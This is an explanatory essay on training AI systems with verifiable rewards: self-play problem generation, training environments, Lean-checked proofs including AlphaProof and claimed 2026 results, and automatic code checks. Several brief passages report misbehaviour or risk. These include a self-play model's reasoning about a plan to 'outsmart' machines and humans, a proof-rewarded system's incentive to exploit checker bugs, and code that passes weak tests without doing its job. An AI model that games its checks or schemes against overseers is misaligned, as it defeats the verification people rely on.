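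He and colleagues also tested whether a model should write checkers rather than answers. Training with Claude's checkers gave 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, and training with answers Claude reasoned out in words gave 68.8%. But when Claude wrote code to compute each answer, the result was 74.9%, within the margin of error of the checkers' result. So most of the benefit seems to come from running code. The grid checker finds the path with the lowest total weight and compares it with the answer, so it relies on the computer's speed, not on checking being easier than solving.

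Variety also helped, though the benefit did not grow steadily. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, training on 25 types of puzzle gave 71.2%, 100 types gave 69.9%, and 400 types gave 75.2%. The collection also depends on the model that wrote it, because the difficulty test removed any program whose puzzles Claude could never solve, even at the easiest level.

### A model that sets its own problems

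Absolute Zero uses a single model as both proposer and solver. Its problems are about short Python programs. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 3, so that an input of 5 gives 13. The model can practise three types of task on it:

- **deduction:** given the program and the input 5, predict the output;
- **abduction:** given the program and the output 13, find an input that produces it;
- **induction:** given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program.

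To propose a deduction or abduction task, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output, so the model does not need to know the answer to its own task. An abduction task can be much harder to solve than to set. If the program multiplies two large primes, the solver has to factor the product to find the input. For induction, the model writes new inputs and a description for an earlier program, and the solver sees only half of the examples. The system rejects programs that crash, import certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice.

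The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *p*, the share of the solver's attempts at the problem that succeed:

reward = 0 if *p* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *p* otherwise

Under this formula, a harder problem earns the proposer more if the solver gets it right at least once, but nothing if every attempt fails. If the solver's true success rate is *s* and it gets *n* attempts, the proposer's average reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)^n. With eight attempts, this reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time, and with 64 attempts, about 6% of the time. Giving the solver more attempts therefore pushes the proposer towards harder problems, but it also takes more computing time per problem.

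Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table compares the results with the best scores that Zhao and colleagues list for models trained from the same starting point on problems that people selected. Each score is the average of a coding score and a mathematics score.

| Starting model | Before training | After Absolute Zero | Best result with human-selected problems |
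|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

The Coder model's score of 50.4 was the highest of any model its size that Zhao and colleagues compared. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on code. Models trained on mathematics problems still did better on that subject, averaging up to 45.8. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to about 13 with 14 billion. These results suggest that a small model's own problems can be about as useful as problems that people selected. They do not show that such problems can take a model past human level, since all the scores are far below it.

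Training the proposer mattered little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.4 instead of 46.8. Reducing the variety of problems lowered the score more, to 43.8 when the prompt left out examples of the model's earlier problems and to 43.3 when the model trained only on deduction.

*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) reports a different result for a similar system: the solver quickly stopped improving when the proposer was frozen. The two findings are compatible because Absolute Zero uses the same weights for both roles, so the proposer kept changing as the solver trained, even without its own reward. *Dual-Play* also found that its solver did much worse when random scores replaced real ones, so its gains did not come merely from the kind of training that helps some Qwen models regardless of the scores.

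Absolute Zero works only on tasks that a Python program can check, and excludes programs with any randomness. The Llama version occasionally produced disturbing passages in its reasoning, including one about a plan to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues did not investigate the cause, and concluded that a system that chooses its own training tasks still needs human oversight.

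### Drift towards easy or pointless problems

Without a verifier, a proposer and solver can quickly go wrong. R-Zero, a system that Dineen and colleagues studied, has the solver answer each question ten times and measures the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer gets the highest reward when that share is about half, and no reward when it is below 30% or above 70%. In the original version, the solver then trains on the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

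In their tests, nearly all the damage happened between the first and second rounds, when the proposer settled on a few types of question. Difficulty was measured on the scale of the solver's accuracy, so higher values mean easier questions. The measure rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion weights and from 0.71 to 0.92 for one with 8 billion. Above 0.7, the typical question was probably too easy to earn the proposer any reward. After five rounds, the larger model's average on six mathematics tests had risen only from 38.9% to 39.4%. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that R-Zero typically stopped improving or got worse after three rounds.

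A verifier prevents wrong answers from entering the training data, but it does not keep the problems varied. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) analysed Absolute Zero and found that the proposer's questions got harder while the model's output became steadily less varied.

Dineen and colleagues tried to restrict the proposer the way a game's rules restrict its players. For each batch of questions, they blocked a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary so that it could not rely on fixed phrases. With a 25% ban, the larger model's average rose to 43.8%, but the smaller model's average fell from 38.3% to 36.5%. Several of the individual scores are also uncertain by a few points, so the remedy is promising but unreliable.

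The quality of a set of problems is hard to measure. The usual measure of difficulty is the solver's pass rate, but a low pass rate can also mean that the question is ambiguous, impossible or tedious. A model may fail to multiply two 12-digit numbers without writing out the steps, and practising this would teach it little about mathematics. Barber and Denain describe a safeguard for tasks with a pass rate of zero, in which a second expert has to solve the task without seeing the answer.

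There are several ways to measure how novel questions are. The simplest counts how many words the questions share, and R-Zero already penalized this kind of repetition. Another uses a program to turn each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then counts the questions that are far from all earlier ones. *R-Diverse* compares the skills the solver uses, because questions that look different can still need the same reasoning. Dineen and colleagues also estimate how much a learner could still learn from the questions. They found that this had stalled, but measures of shared wording did not show this.

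None of these measures can show whether a new and difficult problem is worth solving. In all of these studies, the researchers judged the problems by whether the solver improved on benchmarks that people had written. That works only while the benchmarks are harder than what the model can do.

### The market for problems

AI companies also buy problems, mainly in the form of training environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website, where a model can take actions. Each task adds an instruction and a way to grade the result, and one spreadsheet environment may support hundreds of tasks.

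Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $1,000 each, that would buy a million tasks. That sum is small next to the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

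Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more per task. It assumes 64 attempts at 500,000 tokens each, which at $15 per million tokens comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. A flawed $200 task would waste compute worth far more than the task itself. Mechanize sells such tasks. The token price is an assumption, but at $5 per million tokens the total is $800, still more than many tasks cost.

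The market for expert-written problems has grown quickly. One example is Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists to write and grade problems. Dagens PS reports that it had more than 100,000 experts in its network, paid them over $4 million a day, and passed $2 billion in annualized gross revenue in June 2026. In July it bought a company that designs environments (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). By November, investors valued it at $20 billion, twice as much as a year earlier (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

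Some suppliers say that scarce expertise limits how fast this work can grow. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that training a model to resist malicious instructions requires people skilled at attacking AI systems, and that there are only so many good ones to hire. If companies go too fast, he said, they will "just produce slop". Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that demand was three to four times what the company could supply. Both men sell access to the experts they call scarce, which is a reason for some caution. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, and that the main constraint was managing them and checking their work. Another interviewee worried about contractors secretly using language models to write the tasks.

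Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues more broadly that much of the knowledge needed for AI research is in people's heads or depends on experiments that nobody has run, so collecting it would take months or years even with unlimited money. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects the market to solve this problem, and expects that a system which learns efficiently will need little human data in each new field. Current spending on experts fits either view, because it shows that companies still find problems written by people worth buying, but not how much progress would slow without them.

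### Environments that AI systems build

AI systems already build many training environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments in which models practise using software tools, and reports that DeepSeek has a pipeline for producing thousands. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) lists more than a dozen such generators from 2026 alone, covering websites, phone and desktop applications, command lines and software engineering. Scale-SWE divides the work among three agents, which build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem. *ASTRA* (2026) describes GenEnv, which adjusts the difficulty of its tasks as the model improves.

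ChinaTalk reports that environments lose value as models improve, partly because a developer can eventually make simple ones itself with a model such as GPT-6 Astra. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). That comparison apparently leaves out the contractors who write and grade the problems, so it isn't evidence that AI has replaced them.

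The number of generated environments is a poor measure of their quality. A researcher at one AI company told Barber and Denain that many useless environments exist because people often have a model quickly write a buggy copy of a website. Quality is easiest to control where a program can test the result, as in most of the domains that *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists. In ChinaTalk's example of training a model to make slides, the supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint and also hires consultants and designers to define a good presentation. AI can do much of the programming, but someone still has to decide what counts as good work.

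ReSyn also depended on a stronger model, since Claude wrote the problems for a much smaller Qwen model. A company training the strongest model has no better one to write its problems. Absolute Zero comes closer to this situation because each model wrote its own problems, but its largest model had only 14 billion weights and was still far from the point where people could no longer write problems hard enough for it.

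## Mathematics: from checked proofs to open problems

Mathematics has proof checkers, which need no answer key, and many unsolved problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained against such a checker, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, mathematicians used the same kind of checker to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that one mathematician had written with an AI model. The problem had been open since 1859.

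### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A user states a theorem and then gives short commands, called tactics, that each carry out one step. Suppose the theorem is "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". The first tactic assumes that P and Q are true. The second splits the goal into two smaller goals, proving Q and proving P, and each follows directly from the assumption. After every tactic, Lean displays what the user may assume and what remains to prove. The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that record against the rules of logic, so a faulty tactic does little harm.

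The kernel can have bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. A user can also deliberately leave gaps in a proof, either by marking a step as unfinished with the keyword "sorry" or by adding an axiom to assume something without proving it, so a careful reader looks for both.

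None of this checks whether the formal theorem means what was intended. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who translates "the equation n − 5 = 0 has exactly one solution" without allowing for this gets a false statement, because every number from 0 to 5 is now a solution. That mistake will probably be noticed, because nobody will be able to prove the theorem. A mistranslation that makes a hard problem easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the easy proof and the user may believe the hard problem is solved. Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving.

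According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, Lean code is an important signal, but if an AI system wrote it, readers need to run some tests before relying on it. Lean's kernel has had a soundness bug, and an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs has an incentive to look for such bugs.

### How AlphaProof learns

Until very recently, writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*), so a model that learns by imitation has few to learn from. This makes mathematics a good place to use expert iteration instead. The best-documented example is AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

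A neural network with three billion weights reads the current state of a proof in Lean, proposes several tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A tree search similar to AlphaZero's tries the tactics in Lean and uses the estimates to decide which unfinished proofs to continue. Theorem proving differs from Go in two ways that affect the search. A tactic can be almost any line of text, so the search has no fixed list of legal moves and instead samples tactics from the network, with more samples along promising lines. One tactic can also split a goal into several, all of which need a proof.

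The system loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts. If one part needs three more steps and the other needs eight, the state is worth −8, not −11. Two parts of six steps each would be worth −6, although they take more steps in total. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule partly because it encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

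Training had three stages. The network first learned to predict the next word in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib. In the last and longest stage, it learned from its own searches, which required an enormous supply of problems.

People have written far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language, a process called autoformalization. The model turned about one million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many of these must have been poor translations, but that hardly mattered, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. A mistake in an answer key rewards wrong answers, but a mistranslation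 only replaces one problem with another, and Lean scores attempts at the new problem correctly.

A program called the matchmaker assigned the statements, limited the computing time for each attempt, and randomly chose whether to seek a proof or a disproof. The network then trained on the results. This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days of computing, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Over that time, the share of statements that AlphaProof could neither prove nor disprove kept shrinking, and it solved more competition problems that it had never seen.

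AlphaProof's search also became more efficient. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not do this even with vastly more search, so the network had learned something that extra search could not easily replace.

| Computing time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
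|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad problems in the table exclude geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. On an easier set, miniF2F, the OpenAI prover of 2022 solved 36.6% and the best system before the summer of 2024 solved 43.4%. AlphaProof solved 96.3% of a corrected version in two minutes per problem. Other developers soon nearly caught up on the easy problems but not on the hard ones. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 88.9% on miniF2F but 5.3% on the same Putnam problems.

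The table also shows how much computing the last gains took. Increasing the computing time 360-fold, from two minutes to twelve hours, adds about ten points on the Olympiad problems. Increasing it from 50 to 500 TPU-days adds about four.

### Extra training on one problem

When search alone fails, AlphaProof can train further on a single problem. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof runs its usual learning loop on those. Each variant it proves changes the network a little, and these changes may enable it to prove the original.

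Polu and colleagues had to fill the gaps in difficulty by hand, whereas AlphaProof generates intermediate problems around whatever it is trying to prove. Generating these problems added about 15 points to the results of a twelve-hour search on both the Olympiad and the Putnam problems.

AlphaProof used the method at the 2024 Olympiad. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand as soon as the organisers released them. Four of the five asked for an answer, such as all the functions with some property, as well as a proof. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, guessed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved nearly all the wrong ones. It then proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, after two to three days of extra training on each. One of the three was the hardest problem that year, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof solved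 neither combinatorics problem. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past Olympiads, where it solved 20.3% of the problems, against more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. They matched strong contestants in the quality of their solutions but took longer than the four and a half hours contestants get for three problems. People also translated the problems into formal language for the systems, so the result does not test whether a machine can do that translation faithfully.

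Later provers did better in similar competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven of the twelve problems on the 2025 Putnam, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve. Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad.

### Proofs in ordinary language

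A system that works only in Lean can use only the mathematics that people have formalized in Lean. Language models that reason in ordinary language can draw on the much larger body of written mathematics, and developers train them with RLVR on problems that have a known final answer. But most research problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to check. Developers can have people or another model grade whole proofs, but people are slow and models are less reliable than Lean.

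Hubert and colleagues said that the Olympiad had so far been out of reach for language models of this kind, but in 2025, models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard.

The formal and informal approaches have since largely merged, with informal reasoning used to find ideas and Lean used to catch mistakes. Aristotle combines a search for formal proofs with a separate stage of informal reasoning. OpenAI's agents, which announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, worked out the argument first, and another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean.

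### Problems that nobody had solved

Before crediting a model with solving an open problem, someone has to check that the problem had not already been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions that were already published, according to Mentat (2026).

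In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, however *n* points are arranged on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can never be much larger than in a square grid. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found an arrangement with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Bloom, Noga Alon and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers were among the mathematicians who checked and confirmed the result. According to the blogger stephenvantran (2026), they put the proof into a form that people could read and compared it with earlier work. They relied on their own judgement, not on Lean.

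In August, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* collects evidence that Astra's ability only partly explains this result. Once people knew which problems Astra had solved, older models from OpenAI and Anthropic proved one of the same results in ordinary chat windows. They may not have done so earlier because nobody had asked. But they had the advantage that their users already knew the problem was solvable and which way the answer went.

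The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks, so its total energy stays finite. This settles the version of the official problem that allows such a force. Whether a fluid can break down without one is a separate version.

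OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search by groups of agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own and use tools. The company gave the groups different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. About 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems, showed them that solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

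People therefore made several important decisions, including which problem to pursue and which ideas to share. There is also a dispute over credit. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour about work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports concern about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. It also says the proofs differ significantly.

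In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. If the failures also took three hours each, the total computing per success was equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro.

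OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat any such claim as "unverified" until others can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs. The evidence that the proofs are correct is mixed. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers include some Lean code, and three papers without any have since been retracted because of a sign error. By 12 November, nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on the Lean code.

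The largest claim came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks and released the proof only as Lean code, some 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities took a day to check it. They ran several kernels and confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Two of the kernels come with proofs that they cannot accept a wrong argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers also worked from an export with no runnable code, in case the original files contained malicious code. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University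 of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP and VNP are different, a 1979 conjecture about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. A standard example compares the determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. They look almost the same, but for large grids there is a fast way to calculate the determinant and no known fast way to calculate the permanent.

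| Claim in 2026 | What the Lean code covers | Checks by others |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown, September | The main theorem, by an argument that differs in places from the paper's | Mathematicians at Cambridge and elsewhere accept the theorem and take no position on the paper |
| 722 manuscripts, October | About 45% of the papers have some Lean code | Incomplete; three papers without Lean code retracted |
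| Yang–Mills theory exists, October | OpenAI has not released the proof | Five physicists are examining it |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | The whole proof | Several kernels and a check of the statement |
| VP ≠ VNP, November | Both companies' proofs | Three checkers passed Anthropic's; no full review by mathematicians yet |
| Exact speed limit for matrix multiplication, November | A narrower theorem than the paper's | None announced at publication |

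The last row shows the gap between a formal statement and an intended one. The ordinary method of multiplying two grids of *n* by *n* numbers takes about *n*³ operations. By 2024, mathematicians had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many hoped that it could come arbitrarily close to 2. OpenAI claims that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 2.25, and that any method needs at least half of *n*^2.25 multiplications or divisions. For *n* = 1,000, that is about 2.8 million, against a billion for the ordinary method. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper covers methods that use division, while the Lean code covers only methods that do not. The checker therefore confirmed less than a reader would assume on hearing only that the result came with Lean code.

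### When the code and the paper differ

Lean code can also prove the right theorem without supporting the paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simple case, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof and asked it to turn the argument into Lean code that compiles. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the expression equals 1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the original argument would have trusted a false one.

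OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code differs from the paper in similar ways. To bound the derivatives of one function, the paper uses four further derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five because it is proved by a different method. The same mismatch appears in several Lean theorems. Another bound depends on one quantity in the paper but on two in Lean, where it is proved by a different argument.

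Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing, as a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. Their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that a careful translator will fail on a particular paper. Their work suggests that comparing a paper with its code can be fairly quick. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in one part of the Navier–Stokes proof, it found the difference between four and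 five derivatives in under four minutes.

These mismatches don't affect a training loop, because its reward depends only on whether a formal proof is valid, but they matter to people who want to learn from the result. Mathematicians who study OpenAI's paper may spend months on an argument that nobody has checked. For the Riemann hypothesis, they have no paper to study, and Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of the proof.

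### Past the human record?

In 2024 and 2025, AI systems matched very good students on problems that, as Hubert and colleagues note, draw on a fixed set of concepts.

Unlike the earlier results, the 2026 Riemann proof and Navier–Stokes theorem answer questions that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. Lean checked both, which makes them very hard to dismiss, and there were no human solutions to train a model on. They are the strongest evidence so far that a system can go beyond the limits of human data in at least one field.

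There are still reasons to be careful about how far the result goes beyond what humans can do. Alpöge is an expert who steered Claude towards some approaches, although he wrote that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Hours after his announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof holds up, the problem was barely within reach of humans working without AI.

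Two of the autumn's claims contradict what experts expected. One is the result on matrix multiplication, and the other is OpenAI's published disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposes a limit on how fast any program can solve certain problems and underlies hundreds of papers. The computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are now among those examining the disproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. If both results hold, they are good examples of discoveries that Silver and Sutton thought a reward based on experts' opinions would miss.

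Choosing good questions is a separate skill from solving them, and there is much less evidence that AI has it. The best-known questions of 2026 came from Riemann, Erdős and the Clay Institute, and OpenAI's model received its 4,000 problems ready-made. Hubert and colleagues describe research as building theories as well as solving problems, and call mathematical taste an open question for AI. In a review of early 2026, Anthropic (2026) predicted that tests of AI would have to move towards asking which problems deserve solving. Mathematicians usually judge a question by what it leads to, sometimes decades later. This gives expert iteration little to learn from, because it relies on quick automatic checks.

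Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) observes that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with more than two dimensions. This is one hint that AI systems may be developing theory as well as answering individual questions, since a method that solves many problems is part of what mathematicians mean by a theory. But the results are days old, and specialists will need some time to establish how much of the framework is new.

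Mathematicians also disagree with the companies about what counts as progress. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics. A proof that nobody can follow shows whether a statement is true but teaches people little else.

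Progress in mathematics shows no obvious slowdown near the level of the best humans. Silver-medal performance at the Olympiad and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are 28 months apart. This is evidence against a stall but poor evidence about the rate of progress, because nobody has a scale that covers both results. Spending also rose enormously. Each further gain may have required far more computing than the one before, as AlphaProof's did, without anyone outside the companies being able to tell. Some of the 372 groups of results may also answer questions that few people had worked on.

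### What the companies disclose about training

The link between these results and verifiable rewards is often an inference. Google DeepMind published each stage of AlphaProof's training, and the gains during the main stage came from learning against Lean. OpenAI disclosed much less about the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. It said the model had been in training since 28 August, was still improving, and was "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. Later in September, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did not say in either statement what the model trained on or how it earned rewards.

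Verifiable rewards probably played a large part in these results, since OpenAI has used reinforcement learning on checkable problems in its reasoning models since o1. But a larger base model, better tools, or thousands of agents working at once could also have contributed substantially. The Navier–Stokes effort doesn't show how much each factor mattered, because OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. A verifier can also help without being used in training, by letting agents discard wrong arguments as they search. In that case the verifier would explain why the proofs are correct, but the model's ability to find them would come from something else.

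## Code: tests, measured performance and the parts that nobody checks

A proof is finished when every step is valid, and Lean can check every step. But a program must give the right answers, run fast enough, keep intruders out, and stay clear enough for other programmers to change later. Automatic checks cover the first two requirements fairly well and the last two much less well.

### What each check misses

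Programmers have four main automatic checks. The first three in the table are ordered from the weakest to the strongest evidence that code is correct. Measured speed comes last because it ranks working programs but cannot show that they work.

| Check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | A compiler translates the code into instructions for the computer and rejects code that breaks the language's rules | Whether the code does its job |
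| Tests | A program runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones | Every input that nobody chose |
| Formal verification | A computer checks a proof that the code meets a written specification on every possible input | Anything the specification leaves out or gets wrong |
| Measured speed | A program times the code on a chosen workload | Whether the answers are right, and how fast the code runs on other workloads |

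Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers, and a model writes one that always returns an empty list. It compiles and runs faster than any real sorting function. It passes a test that checks only whether the output is in ascending order, since an empty list has nothing out of order. It can also be formally proved that the output is always in order. To rule the function out, someone has to think to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

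Formal verification is rare because it takes so much work. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published projects have often needed between three and ten lines of proof for each line of code. Programmers mostly reserve it for small, critical components such as cryptography. Because speed is measured as a number, a search can distinguish a small improvement from none, whereas the other checks usually return only a pass or a fail.

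### Searching for programs with a scorer

Google DeepMind built two systems that search for programs by following a numerical score, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. FunSearch's best-known result concerns a puzzle based on the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that fit a certain pattern. The deck has 81 cards with four features each, and the largest collection that contains no such triple has 20 cards. Mathematicians also study how large such a collection can be in bigger decks. With eight features, the deck has 6,561 cards, and the largest collection known before FunSearch had 496.

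FunSearch looked for a short function that decides which card to add next. Its loop works as follows:

1. A person writes a program that scores solutions and a simple function to start from.
2. The system puts a few of the best functions so far into a prompt and asks a language model for a better one.
3. The model writes a new function.
4. The scorer runs it, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise records its score.
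5. The function joins a stored population, which the system divides into groups so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach.
6. The next prompt draws on the updated population.

FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards. Any two cards determine the third that would complete a triple, so a checker only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third card is not in the collection.

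AlphaEvolve can edit much longer programs and track several scores at once. Google DeepMind reported that it tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known solution on about 75% of them and beating it on about 20%. One result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Genewein and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with improving chip circuits, and *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that it improved the scheduling of work in data centres. Google DeepMind chose the mathematical problems and counted the improvements itself, but others can easily confirm a better solution to a problem of this kind.

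Repeating the search is harder than checking what it found. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tests an open-source system on some of AlphaEvolve's problems, but it had to use AlphaEvolve's published numbers for comparison because Google's system is closed. It is also unclear how much the repeated rounds contribute. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a similar search in which the best of 25 programs appeared in the first generation, and some later ones made only marginal improvements.

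People still supply a lot of the direction. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. A scorer that omits a constraint can reward solutions that break it, as with the empty list.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve their stored programs without changing the language model, so the model starts each problem no better than it started the last. Expert iteration would also train the model on the programs that scored well, to improve its next proposals. ThetaEvolve, which *CodeEvolve* uses as a comparison, does apply reinforcement learning, and it has matched the best known results on some of the same problems. The discoveries of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are therefore good evidence that search with a scorer that needs little compute can beat the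 human record on particular problems, but not that training on such scores makes a model better at programming in general.

### Training on a program verifier

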